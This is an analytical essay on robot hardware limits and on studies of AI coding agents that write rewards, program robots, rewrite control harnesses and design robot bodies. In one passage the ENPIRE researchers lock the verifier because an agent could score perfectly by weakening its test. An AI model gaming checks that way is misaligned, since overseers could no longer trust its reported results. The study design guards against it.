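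The main potential limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints that trade a motor's speed for turning force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the number produced in 2025, so reducers aren't limiting production yet. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (the motors and gears that move its joints) in each hand. If other companies copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, and supply could then limit production. Tesla says the hands are the hardest part of the robot to design.

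Battery life is a problem for robots, though battery supply isn't. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but can't cope with rough ground. Robots that are supposed to make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day therefore need charging breaks, spare batteries or a cable.

Software can make up for some hardware weaknesses. Physical Intelligence's robots do fairly precise work with simple grippers, and if more tasks can be done that way, companies may not need hands with 50 actuators for most jobs. This is one of the more plausible ways computing power could ease a hardware limit, but it's hard to see in the usual statistics.

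### Is there a common unit?

Researchers have no agreed unit for comparing learned policies, hand-engineered control and better hardware. Success rates can't serve as one. π0.5 succeeded in at least 93% of attempts in each group of LIBERO tasks, but in only 40% on Xiaomi's four new tasks and 12.7% on the 11 RoboChallenge tasks. Those rates depend on the tasks and the preparation at least as much as on the model. Several other measures are better candidates.

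| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head wins against an old policy | Works for any task two robots can both try | Can improve without the robot completing more tasks |
| Success after 100 demonstrations | Holds the task data fixed | Leaves out hand-engineered control |
| Hours between human interventions | Matters directly to customers | Depends on how easy the job is |
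| Cost of reaching a fixed success rate on a new task | Covers both learning and engineering | Few developers publish their full costs |

Head-to-head comparisons would need a fixed opponent. In the usual statistical model, policy A beats policy B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. If next year's best policy won 75% of its trials against this year's, its score would be 1.1 points higher. But a robot can win a comparison just by failing less badly than its opponent, so scores could rise for years before anyone had a robot worth buying.

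Nguyen and colleagues' 100-demonstration test is the most practical option for learned policies. They have published the demonstrations, so anyone with the same robots and tasks could repeat the test in a year. The test would be even more useful if it also included a team of engineers working on the same tasks within a fixed budget.

The cost of reaching a fixed success rate comes closest to what the original claim is about. If $F$ is the shared cost of pretraining a model or building a software library, $n$ the number of tasks that use it, and $c$ the extra cost of each task, including people's time, the average cost is

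$$C = \frac{F}{n} + c$$

Suppose that pretraining costs \$10 million and each new task costs another \$2,000, while engineers need \$40,000 to program a task by hand and have no shared costs. Learning becomes cheaper after about 260 tasks. This calculation takes account of Brooks's objection by including the cost of the people who build the model, and of Sutton's argument by spreading the cost of a general method over many tasks.

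Whether learning or engineering is cheaper can depend on the success rate required. If those costs are for 90% reliability, and reaching 99% raises the learned policy's cost per task to \$50,000 but leaves the engineers' cost unchanged, learning never catches up. Published results also report different success rates. Physical Intelligence used under nine hours of task data for most of a set of difficult household tasks, but succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot needed 2,000 demonstrations to reach 70% on an easy version of the task, and with 3,000 it reached 40% on a messier version. Neither result shows how much it would cost to reach 99%, the success rate at which warehouses buy robots.

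## AI agents that do the robot engineer's work

Engineers do much of the work of teaching a robot a new task. They write its reward function, check its attempts and fix its code. If coding agents could do this work, computing power would replace some of the engineers' hours as well as some hand-written controllers. Researchers first tried this with the reward function alone.

### Writing rewards

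Reward design is slow. In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Eureka uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to do the trial and error.

GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward in it, and writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some of them crash, but even if each had an independent 80% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 crash would be only $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. The system trains a policy with each working reward and scores the policy with a fitness function, such as whether the robot completed the task. GPT-4 then receives the best reward, its score, and a summary of how each term changed during training. If a term hardly changed, GPT-4 can rescale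 or replace it. It writes 16 new versions, and the cycle runs for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran five such searches per task, which makes

$$5 \times 5 \times 16 = 400$$

candidate rewards, most of which need their own training run. If a run took 20 minutes, as Rudin and colleagues' walking policy did, 400 runs would take five and a half days on one GPU. At the four hours that Hwangbo and colleagues needed, they would take more than two months. Fast simulation therefore did more than shorten training. It made it practical to search for rewards by brute force.

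Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones on 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. The human rewards came with the benchmarks and were written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in their breakdown Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine general tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%. With a training schedule that went from easier to harder versions of the task, Eureka also got a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, which the team says nobody had done before.

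It's hard to say whether the comparison was fair. The training settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings to work with them. But Eureka had 400 attempts and could check each one against the fitness function that decided the result, while the researchers may have stopped as soon as their reward was good enough. People also wrote the fitness function. That's usually easy in a simulator, where the program has the exact position of every object, but with real objects somebody has to build a verifier that works from camera images.

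### Programming a robot dog

Before an engineer can train anything on a real robot, the robot has to accept commands from a computer and send back its sensor data. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model helps with this. In August 2025, the company randomly split eight employees with little or no robotics experience into two teams of four and gave each team a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use the company's model, Claude Opus 4.1.

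The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect information online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But once connected, that team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of which was a distraction.

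Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks by itself, and got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported a repeat of the programming tasks with Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7's times in the table are averages of three trials.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
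|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five timed tasks | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. The improvement over Opus 4.1 took less than a year. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they attribute the gain to general scaling. If they are right, the computing power that companies use for language models also speeds up some robot engineering, without any robot data.

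The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how well the humans knew the robot. The teams spent much of their time finding out how this particular robot worked. An engineer who had used it before would already know how to connect to it, so the model's lead over an expert would probably be much smaller. None of the tasks involved low-level control, such as writing a policy for the leg motors, and the manufacturer had already programmed the robot to walk.

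Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to bring it back. People steering by hand had brought the ball back by watching where it went and correcting their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers did write a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so an experienced person beat the model on the one task that required continuous correction. Ilie and colleagues think that current versions of Claude would very likely succeed with more time and better supporting software.

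### Experiments on real robots

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the longer job of choosing a training method, running it on a real robot, studying the failures and trying again. Each robot station has two arms, several cameras, one consumer GPU and its own agent. The team, which includes Goldberg, is from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley.

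For each task, a person and an agent first set limits on where the robot's arms may move. They then build a verifier, which checks whether an attempt succeeded, and a way to reset the task. The person records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the verifier must be. The agent writes a program to tell successes from failures and tests it on labelled examples that it may not train on. For inserting a pin into a hole, the program combines the pin's position in the camera image, the gripper's height and the force on the gripper. For a zip tie, it checks from two angles that the strap has gone through the head, because a single view can be misleading.

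The reset is a program that puts everything back after each attempt. The agent writes it using ready-made tools for finding objects, tracking them and planning movements. The reset takes the robot to the start of the hardest part of the task, so in pin insertion each attempt begins with the pin already in the gripper, above the hole. People assess these programs until they work reliably. After that, the agent can use them but not change them, because it could otherwise get a perfect score by weakening the test.

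The next stage runs without people. The agent receives a goal, such as 50 successful pin insertions in a row, basic training code, and internet access. It reads papers, forms a hypothesis, edits the code, trains a policy, runs it on the robot, and reviews the logs and videos. The grippers limit their force, so a bad attempt stalls instead of breaking a part.

In one run on pin insertion, a team of agents tried more than 70 ideas, and a few of them accounted for most of the progress. The most useful idea, keeping reinforcement learning from moving the policy too far from the demonstrations, raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. A correction to the controller added 1.3 points, and a different batch size (the amount of data in each training update) added 0.9. Robot researchers already knew these methods, but the agents found out by experiment which ones helped with this task. That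 kind of testing is a large part of what engineers do.

### What 99% success means here

Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on several precise tasks, including pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. They count an attempt as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If a first try and eight retries were independent, each with probability $p$ of success, the overall rate would be

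$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^9$$

and $P$ reaches 99% when $p$ is only 40%. The retries aren't independent, since the robot can respond to what went wrong, so this doesn't reveal the policy's true success rate per try. It does mean that a score of 99% is compatible with a policy that usually misses on its first try. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery is what matters in practice. That's reasonable for a pin, which the robot can push again, but less so for a part that breaks when the robot misses.

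Fifty successes in a row is also a weaker standard than it sounds. A policy that succeeds 98% of the time has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of passing, and an agent that fails the test can run it again.

The agents also reached 100% success at pin insertion faster than a leading method in which a person supervises the training. This is the study's main comparison with human-directed engineering, but the agents started from the same method they were compared against. Several of the same researchers had developed it in earlier work, and they built it into the training system in which the agents experimented. The comparison also covers only the training of the policy and leaves out the human work on the verifier and the reset.

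Whether the agents save human time overall depends on how often people can reuse that set-up. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a one-time effort, and it does serve every robot and every later experiment on the same task. The set-up time hardly matters for a factory that inserts the same pin for years. But a home robot constantly faces new tasks, and if each one needs its own verifier, people would do less training and more testing, and their total work might not fall. Some knowledge does carry over between tasks. After the agents wrote down what they had learned from pin insertion, other agents used those notes to reach a high success rate at seating a graphics card in a motherboard.

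### Where simulation made the job look easy

In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position without gripping it. The agents wrote the controllers for this task as ordinary code instead of training a network, so the result is similar to hand-engineered control, except that no person wrote it.

Xiao and colleagues tested three agents: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three solved the task in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot. In simulation, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long.

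The researchers blame friction, contact and robot movements that vary between trials and between machines. This variation causes the usual reality gap, and it also makes the engineering harder because an agent can't easily tell whether its last change helped. Reliably detecting an increase in the success rate from 80% to 90%, for example, takes about 200 attempts with each version. At 30 seconds per attempt, that comparison takes more than three hours on one robot. In a simulator, the agent can replay both versions from identical starting positions, many at a time.

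This failure limits what we can conclude from other results in simulation. An agent that solves a simulated robot task in two hours may be a good programmer and still be unable to get the same task working on a physical robot. For the later tasks, Xiao and colleagues encouraged the agents to combine hand-written rules with trained networks, which helped them cope with the variation.

### Eight robots instead of one

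More robots allow more experiments at once. In the larger fleets, each robot had its own agent, and the agents shared code and results through a common repository, so each could copy changes that had worked on other robots. Going from one robot to eight cut the time needed to reach a perfect score on Push-T from about five hours to two, and to reach near-perfect success on pin insertion from more than 90 minutes to about 40.

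Eight times the hardware therefore made Push-T 2.5 times as fast. The fleet used 16 robot-hours for a job that takes one robot five. A simple model divides the work into a share $s$ that extra robots can't shorten and a remainder that they split evenly:

$$\frac{T(N)}{T(1)} = s + \frac{1 - s}{N}$$

With $N = 8$ and a ratio of 0.4, $s$ is about 0.31. On this model, no number of robots could finish the job in less than 1.6 hours. That estimate is based on only two fleet sizes, and it's probably optimistic because it assumes coordination doesn't get harder as the fleet grows.

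With larger fleets of robots, the agents spent more of their time summarising one another's work, and each robot spent a smaller share of the time moving. The number of tokens used per minute grew roughly in line with the fleet up to four robots, then rose sharply at eight. The total number of tokens needed for a successful policy also grew much faster than the time needed fell. Larger fleets therefore produced a working policy sooner but at a higher cost, which someone who needs one urgently might accept.

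The robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. More computing power could shorten those pauses by making the language model faster, until the robots were busy nearly all the time. After that, the speed of the physical trials would limit progress.

### Rewriting the code around a policy

An engineer can also improve a robot without retraining it, by changing the program between the policy and the motors. This program, called a harness, can pass on the policy's action, consult another vision model, or move the arm directly. Engineers usually write a new harness by hand for each robot or set of tasks.

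In *RoboArchitect*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave this work to a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5. The first harness passes the policy's actions through unchanged. A simulated robot runs a set of practice episodes, and the agent studies the recordings for causes of failure and writes a new version of the harness. The system keeps the new version only if it succeeds more often on the same episodes. After at most five rounds, the researchers test the final harness on episodes the agent has never had access to.

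The fixes resemble those of a human engineer. One policy reached for a frying pan instead of a moka pot because the pan stood where the pot had been in its training data. The new harness located the pot with a vision model and steered the arm there. Another policy pushed a toaster-oven door too gently to close it, so the agent made the movement larger. Some harnesses also kept records of what had worked. One recorded that the gripper failed to lift a carrot when it closed at 18% of the carrot's height but succeeded at 45%, and it used such ratios to grasp other objects.

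Averaged over ten combinations of policy and benchmark, the score rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in unfamiliar scenes and from 12.7% to 40.2% on unfamiliar tasks. After one revision, the score in unfamiliar scenes was 21.4%, so about two thirds of the gain there came from later rounds, when the agent could study the failures of its own code.

The largest gains came where the policy didn't work at all. A general-purpose policy called X-VLA failed every attempt with one robot arm because it kept the gripper open at every step. The agent's final harness replaced X-VLA entirely with code and vision models, and the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts in unfamiliar scenes. A version of X-VLA with extra training for this benchmark succeeded in 70.8%. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the version with extra training did better, succeeding in 87.5% of attempts compared with 66.7% for the harness.

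This result counts against the simplest version of the claim that learning beats engineering, because the AI system made the robot much better by writing a controller, and the learned policy contributed nothing. It also offers a partial solution to the shortage of robot data, since the agent did in five rounds of programming what would otherwise take new demonstrations. But Wu and colleagues ran every test in simulation, and the Push-T results show that this kind of code can fail on a real robot. They also cite a July 2026 study by Anthropic researchers and others, which found that coding models do better when they can use trained robot policies than when they control low-level movements themselves.

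### Smaller gains with better policies

A month earlier, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported more modest results in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*. People built most of their harness, HexaAnything. During the task, a language model runs the harness, records which steps are complete, and calls a learned policy, XR-1, for the movements. This study and RoboArchitect both used RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, but with different policies and test conditions, so only the change within each row of the table is meaningful.

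| Study | Test | Policy alone | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Unfamiliar scenes | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Unfamiliar tasks | 73.5% | 77.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | All 50 tasks | 56.6% | 61.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | Unfamiliar multi-step tasks | 34.3% | 38.3% |

Wu and colleagues used XR-1 here, which had been trained on RoboCasa365 and was one of the best policies available for it. Similarly, when they put one harness around versions of X-VLA already trained for each benchmark, the average score rose only from 45.9% to 47.0%. RoboArchitect's fourfold average improvement therefore comes mostly from raising the scores of policies in settings they hadn't been trained for. It is weak evidence of how quickly an agent can improve a policy that already works.

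The harness can still matter a lot on particular tasks. In one, the robot has to put a kebab and some bread into an oven and then close the door. XR-1 sometimes closed the door with the kebab still on the plate. HexaAnything checked that both foods were inside before it let the robot close the door, and success rose from 17% to 48%. More time alone wouldn't have fixed this sort of mistake. On a hot dog serving task, XR-1 completed 22 of 100 attempts, and 21 when allowed twice as many steps, while HexaAnything completed 37.

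Gao and colleagues give a reason such policies need supervision. They trained a policy on the LIBERO benchmark with the written instructions hidden, and it still succeeded in 92.3% of attempts, compared with 96.2% for a policy that received them. The policy had mostly learned which movement goes with which scene. A program that tracks the actual goal can correct this, as long as the policy can carry out the movements.

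A separate experiment is closer to automated engineering. A coding agent repeatedly revised the tools that a robot used for three simulated tasks, while the tasks and tests stayed the same. Over two rounds of revision, the success rate rose from 0% to 80% for folding cloth and from 0% to 100% for pressing numbered buttons. For pouring from a vase, it fell from 40% to 0% after the first round, then rose to 100% after the second.

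These percentages come from very few trials, only five for the cloth. The human operator who picked the robot's grasp points used information about the cloth's position that a real robot wouldn't have. Without that information, the final tool worked in three of the five original trials and four of five new ones. Gao and colleagues say the cloth tool took one day to develop, but they didn't have an engineer build the same tool for comparison.

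They repeated the process on a real two-armed robot, with a tool for throwing blocks into a bowl. The agent's first version opened the gripper on a timer. Recordings showed that the arm lagged a quarter of a second behind its commands, so the agent tied the release to the arm's measured position. A person then supplied a video of a human throw, and the agent used it to make an overhand version. The operator judged the results, and the team rejected two of the agent's changes after trying them on the robot. The finished tool got every block into the bowl in one of three trials. In five other tabletop tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and serving hot dogs, the robot succeeded in all three trials. Three trials are too few to show that the robot is reliable, but they show that agents can get some real tasks working quickly with a person nearby to judge the outcome.

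Engineers also take measurements, as Hwangbo and colleagues did when they recorded ANYmal's motors to correct their simulator. Gao and colleagues tested a related skill in a simulated physics laboratory, where an AI agent had to plan an experiment, place weights on a spring with a robot arm, read a ruler, and calculate the spring's stiffness. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agent was off by 1.3% on average over ten runs. With the weaker Qwen3.8-Max, only five of ten runs produced a valid measurement, and those were off by 12.4% on average. If agents could measure real machines as accurately as the Claude agent measured the simulated spring, they could take over some of the work of closing the reality gap.

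### Improving the improver

In all these systems, people designed the procedure the agent follows. Eureka always writes 16 rewards per round, for example, and RoboArchitect always keeps the version with the best practice score. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent edit part of the procedure. A hyperagent is a program with two parts. One does a task, such as writing rewards for a simulated robot, and the other rewrites the whole program, including its own instructions for making changes. The system tests each new version and stores it in an archive as a possible starting point for later versions.

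Zhang and colleagues, several of whom did the work at Meta, report that the method improved reward design on tasks it hadn't practised on and did significantly better than an earlier self-improving system whose procedure was partly fixed. The programs developed ways to remember past results and track their own performance. A rewriting part that had developed on robot rewards and scientific paper reviews also produced better programs for grading mathematics. But the underlying language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which version to build on all stayed fixed in the main experiments, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

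Gao and colleagues did update a language model. They collected records of HexaAnything's work, including some from a model they had trained in an earlier round, mixed them with other training data, and trained an open model with 27 billion parameters on the mixture. They report results only for this later model. In the same harness, its success rate was 60.5% before the training and 61.7% after, with 2,500 trials for each figure. If those trials were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much almost 40% of the time, so the gain may be due to chance.

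The systems also do not change the robot's body, although coding agents such as RoboBuilder have begun to work on that. Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid, has presented "self-evolving robots" as the next big leap for humanoids, according to TechRadar. For now this is a plan, like Tesla's Optimus Academy. A robot that practises without supervision will need a safe way to reset after each attempt and a reliable test of whether the attempt worked, both of which people helped to build for ENPIRE.

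## AI agents that design the robot's body

A better policy can't give a robot longer legs. Honor's engineers had to do that themselves before the 100 metres, but researchers have been trying to automate such changes for decades, usually by treating design as a search. A program proposes a body and a controller, simulates them, and gives the result a score, such as the distance travelled. It then varies the design and repeats. If $d$ is the body, $u$ the controller and $F$ the score, the search looks for

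$$\max_{d}\,\max_{u}\,F(d,u)$$

A robot body with longer legs may score badly only because its controller was trained for shorter ones, so a fair test of each body requires training a new controller. Rudin and colleagues' walking policy took 20 minutes to train. At that rate, testing a thousand bodies would occupy one GPU for about two weeks.

### Evolved robots from a 3D printer

*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) used a search method based on evolution. The search started with 200 designs that had no parts. The program scored each design by how far it moved in a fixed time, then copied the more successful ones with random changes, such as a longer bar, a new artificial neuron, or a link that let a neuron change a bar's length. Usually nothing moved for tens of generations, and a full run simulated about 100,000 designs.

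A 3D printer then made three of the successful designs, including their joints, in 12 to 22 hours each. People only had to snap in the motors. The distances in the table are adjusted for the smaller size of the printed robots.

| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

The robot with the lowest score in simulation went furthest in reality. The other two slipped, because the simulator's friction model was unrealistic. Three robots are too few to show a pattern, but there is reason to expect one, because a search through 100,000 designs tends to find the ones that benefit from the simulator's mistakes.

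### A walking robot in 26 seconds

Evolutionary search wastes most of its simulations, because a low score doesn't reveal which part of the body was at fault. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, used a simulator that can calculate this. Their starting point was a flat, soft body with 64 holes and 64 muscles in random places. Each hole has a position and a radius, and each muscle has a position, which makes 320 adjustable numbers. After every simulation, the program works backwards through the physics to find how a small change in each number $p$ would have changed the robot's speed $F$. In its simplest form, it then changes all the numbers at once by the rule

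$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial p}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Varying the numbers one at a time would take 320 extra simulations to get the same information.

An AI took nine rounds of changes to turn a body that only bounced in place into one that walked on legs at half its length per second. The whole design process took 26 seconds on a laptop, according to *Instant Evolution* (2023), Northwestern Engineering's account of the work Sam Kriegman led at the university. When the AI started from 100 random points, the average speed was almost as high.

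To build the robot, the team printed moulds, cast two halves in silicone and glued them together. The curing steps alone took 2 hours and 42 minutes, over 370 times as long as designing the robot, so a faster design algorithm would barely shorten the time needed to produce a physical robot.

The finished robot was 5 cm wide and moved when an outside air supply inflated its muscles, twice a second. The team coated the robot and the ground with cornstarch to match the simulated friction, and used rails to keep the robot going straight. It travelled significantly further than a randomly designed robot the team also built, but according to Northwestern Engineering, it "can do little more than shuffle forward". Matthews and colleagues caution that their method of altering a body may not work with metal parts and rotating motors, which most useful robots have.

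### Ten obstacles and a box of parts

Coding agents can design with ordinary mechanical parts by writing a program that sets where each part goes. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, tested how well Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do this. The agents had an inventory of about 3,000 pieces that fit together like toy bricks, including beams, pins, gears, chains, wheels, motors and battery boxes.

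Each agent had to design robots for ten obstacles, each with three levels of difficulty: a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw, and a U-turn on a tilted plate. The agent also wrote a timed list of motor commands. Like the robots from 2000 and 2023, these robots had no sensors to guide them, so they couldn't correct mistakes as they moved.

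A design passed if the simulated robot reached the goal in time and stayed upright there for five seconds. The robot also had to do this when it started a millimetre off course or 50 milliseconds late. The agent had 30 simulations per task. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add one kind of 3D-printed part that it designed itself.

The inventory has 132 types of part. If each new part can go in ten places and four orientations, the number of possible robots with only 25 pieces is roughly

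$$\frac{(132 \times 10 \times 4)^{25}}{25!} \approx 10^{68}$$

Dividing by $25!$ avoids counting the same robot again for every order of assembly. Designs that passed had a median of 114 pieces, so no computer could try all the possibilities.

The agents ran 16,427 simulations of 12,774 robots, and over 70% of the simulations went into making designs lighter or faster. The median improvements cut weight to between 52% and 70% of the original and crossing time to between 22% and 58%. But the team built only one of these improved versions, and Lipson and Pollack's results are a reason to be wary of robots that a search has pushed to an extreme in simulation.

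### Correcting the simulator

The first version of the simulator relied on public data about the parts. Fifteen early designs passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears disengaged. This gap between simulation and reality is harder to close than it is for a walking policy, because the simulator has to be accurate for robots that nobody has built yet.

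Opus 5.5 then worked on the simulator. It asked for simple measurements, which people made by tilting the course boards or hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way. One type of pin resisted less than a fifth of the turning force the simulator had assumed. The agent also compared videos of real runs with their simulations and added missing effects, such as joints that peel apart and chains that skip. It kept a change only if the simulator then matched both the videos used for fitting and a separate set.

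The best evidence on the corrected simulator comes from the designs that agents later made with it. Nehme and colleagues built every design that passed and gave each one up to three tries to succeed once.

| Level | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Share of passes that held | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 of 40 | 30 | 77% | 75% |
| 2 | 28 of 40 | 19 | 68% | 48% |
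| 3 | 19 of 40 | 8 | 42% | 20% |
| All | 86 of 120 | 57 | 66% | 48% |

Going from none of 15 to two thirds is a big improvement, and an agent did most of the analysis behind it. But the last column is the more useful measure of what the agents can design, and it falls steeply with difficulty. At level 3, they produced a working robot for only one task in five. (This may slightly understate their ability, since a design that failed in simulation might still have crossed the real course.)

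### Learning from failed robots

When a robot failed at level 1 or 2, the agent that designed it was told of the failure and given the videos. One of Opus 5.5's robots had spoked wheels that climbed over the bumps in simulation but spun against a ridge on the real course. The agent lowered the friction coefficient between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30 in the simulation, and the robot got stuck there too. The agent then designed a version with leg-like wheels and a worm gear, which crossed the real course.

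After one round of redesign, the number of failures fell from 18 to 5, and the share of simulated passes that were also passes in reality rose from 73% to 93%. The agents usually replaced the mechanism when a robot had failed partway across, and all seven of those replacements worked. When a robot had barely started, they mostly adjusted the existing machine.

These results measure recovery from a known failure on a known course, so they don't show that the agents' next designs would be more reliable. Some of the gain could also be luck, because every redesign got up to three new tries and the team didn't rebuild the failed robots unchanged to see how many would cross the second time. Nehme and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the redesigns rather than the agents' changes to the simulator, but they didn't test the two separately.

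### Almost two hours per test

People built all 135 robots by hand. Nehme and colleagues estimate that assembly, repairs and testing took 240 hours, or about 1.8 hours per robot. They based the estimate on one robot with 125 pieces, which took 43 seconds per piece to assemble and another half hour for repairs, resets and filming.

Simulated tests were much faster than physical ones. The agents spent about 1,370 hours on the lighter and faster designs, or seven minutes per simulation, including the time to study the last result and write the next version. A typical successful design took about ten simulations. At that pace, the agent would work for 70 minutes, and building and testing the robot would take another 107 minutes. If the agent worked instantly, the round would shrink from about three hours to 1.8 hours. Robots with printed parts took longer still, because printing averaged more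 than five hours per robot.

The agents can also work in parallel on as many computers as a laboratory can afford, while building each additional robot takes more human hours. One person working full-time would need about eleven years to build all 12,774 designs. More builders would finish sooner, but they would still have to wait for each robot to fail before redesigning it.

Designs with fewer pieces could shorten the physical step, though. The median passing robot had 2.6 times as many pieces as the passing robot with the fewest pieces for the same task, because no task rewarded the agents for making a robot easy to build. At 43 seconds per piece, cutting 114 pieces to 44 would reduce the time per test from nearly two hours to about one. This would save more time per round than making the agents twice as fast. These times are for robots built from ready-made bricks, and a robot with custom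 metal parts might take weeks to make.

### What the agents knew already

Nehme and colleagues compared the agents with random search and with a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary method that also combines parts of different designs. Neither method passed any task when given the same 30 simulations per task as the agents. With 300 simulations per task, they passed three of 20 runs at the easiest level.

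Neither search method had much chance of succeeding. Lipson and Pollack's evolutionary search used over 3,000 times as many simulations as the evolutionary search here got per task. The searches also had to build from a fixed menu of steps, such as adding an axle, a gear train or an arm, while the agents could place any part anywhere the rules allowed. Nehme and colleagues describe the searches as a reference, not the strongest possible competition. The comparison shows that agents need far fewer attempts than blind search, but a larger search might still succeed.

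The agents probably needed fewer attempts because they started with better ideas. Opus 5.5 passed with its first idea in 57% of its runs, and trying more ideas didn't predict success. The first design typically contained at least half of the final design's parts. Nehme and colleagues suggest that the agents' main advantage is their built-in engineering knowledge. The agents had no internet access, so they could use only what they had learned in training and the documents the team supplied. People had worked out most of that knowledge long before, by building vehicles, cranes and gearboxes. The agents also needed feedback from the simulator, without which the best model passed only two of the 30 tasks.

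This complicates the disagreement between Sutton and Brooks. The agents used general methods to learn from large amounts of data, as Sutton would recommend, but Brooks could reply that the data recorded centuries of human engineering. Agents that depend on this knowledge might improve quickly until they catch up with human designers and then slow down, because going further would require experiments of their own. The RoboBuilder results don't test whether this slowdown would happen.

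### No human designers took part

The study can't show that agents design robots faster or better than engineers, because it included no human designers. An engineer with the same box of parts could build a design and push it over the obstacle by hand, and might need few or no simulations for a level-1 ramp. The study also tested only current models, once each per task, so it doesn't measure how quickly agents are improving. Later models and human engineers could attempt the same tasks, since Nehme and colleagues plan to release the parts list and instructions for building the obstacles.

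AI has been compared with human designers on a simpler problem. *Generative AI Driven Jumping Robot Design Using Diffusion Models* describes a method that generates new shapes for parts of a robot that people have already designed. According to MIT's *Using generative AI to help robots jump higher and land safely*, the resulting robot jumped about two feet, 41% higher than a similar one the researchers had made themselves. This is evidence that AI can improve on a human design, but the single comparison measured jump height, not development time, and people designed most of both robots.

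### One robot for all ten obstacles

Each agent passed at least nine of the ten level-1 obstacles when it could design a separate robot for each obstacle. Nehme and colleagues then asked the agents for a single robot that could cross all ten, with 300 simulations to develop it. The agents could print the whole frame and write a different motor program for every obstacle, so only the body had to stay the same.

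None of the four came close. Their robots crossed three to six obstacles in simulation and two to six in reality. The obstacles require conflicting designs, since the bumps need high ground clearance, the bridge a narrow body, the wall a long reach, and the rope a light frame that can hang from above. An agent can't resolve these conflicts by improving one mechanism at a time, because a change that helps on the wall may make the robot too heavy for the rope.

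Dividing the work among several agents helped somewhat. Ten specialist agents each worked on one obstacle, and another agent combined their designs. The best versions of this setup raised the simulated result to seven obstacles for every model except Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's specialists had solved nine obstacles separately, but the combined robot failed at the rope and the U-turn. An early version cut Opus 5.5's result from five obstacles to two. Each version ran only once, so a difference of one obstacle could easily be due to chance.

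Engineers face this kind of conflict in almost every product, and they usually have to consider cost, safety and durability too. Matthews and colleagues avoided it by improving only speed, and they describe designing for several qualities and behaviours at once as an unsolved problem. For now, agents are much better at designing a machine for one obstacle than the general-purpose body that a household robot would need.

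## Whether improvements speed up further improvements

RoboBuilder's agents designed 12,774 robots, but the language models behind them did not change. In a feedback loop, the models would also have improved, by enough to make up for each round being harder than the last.

### A growth model

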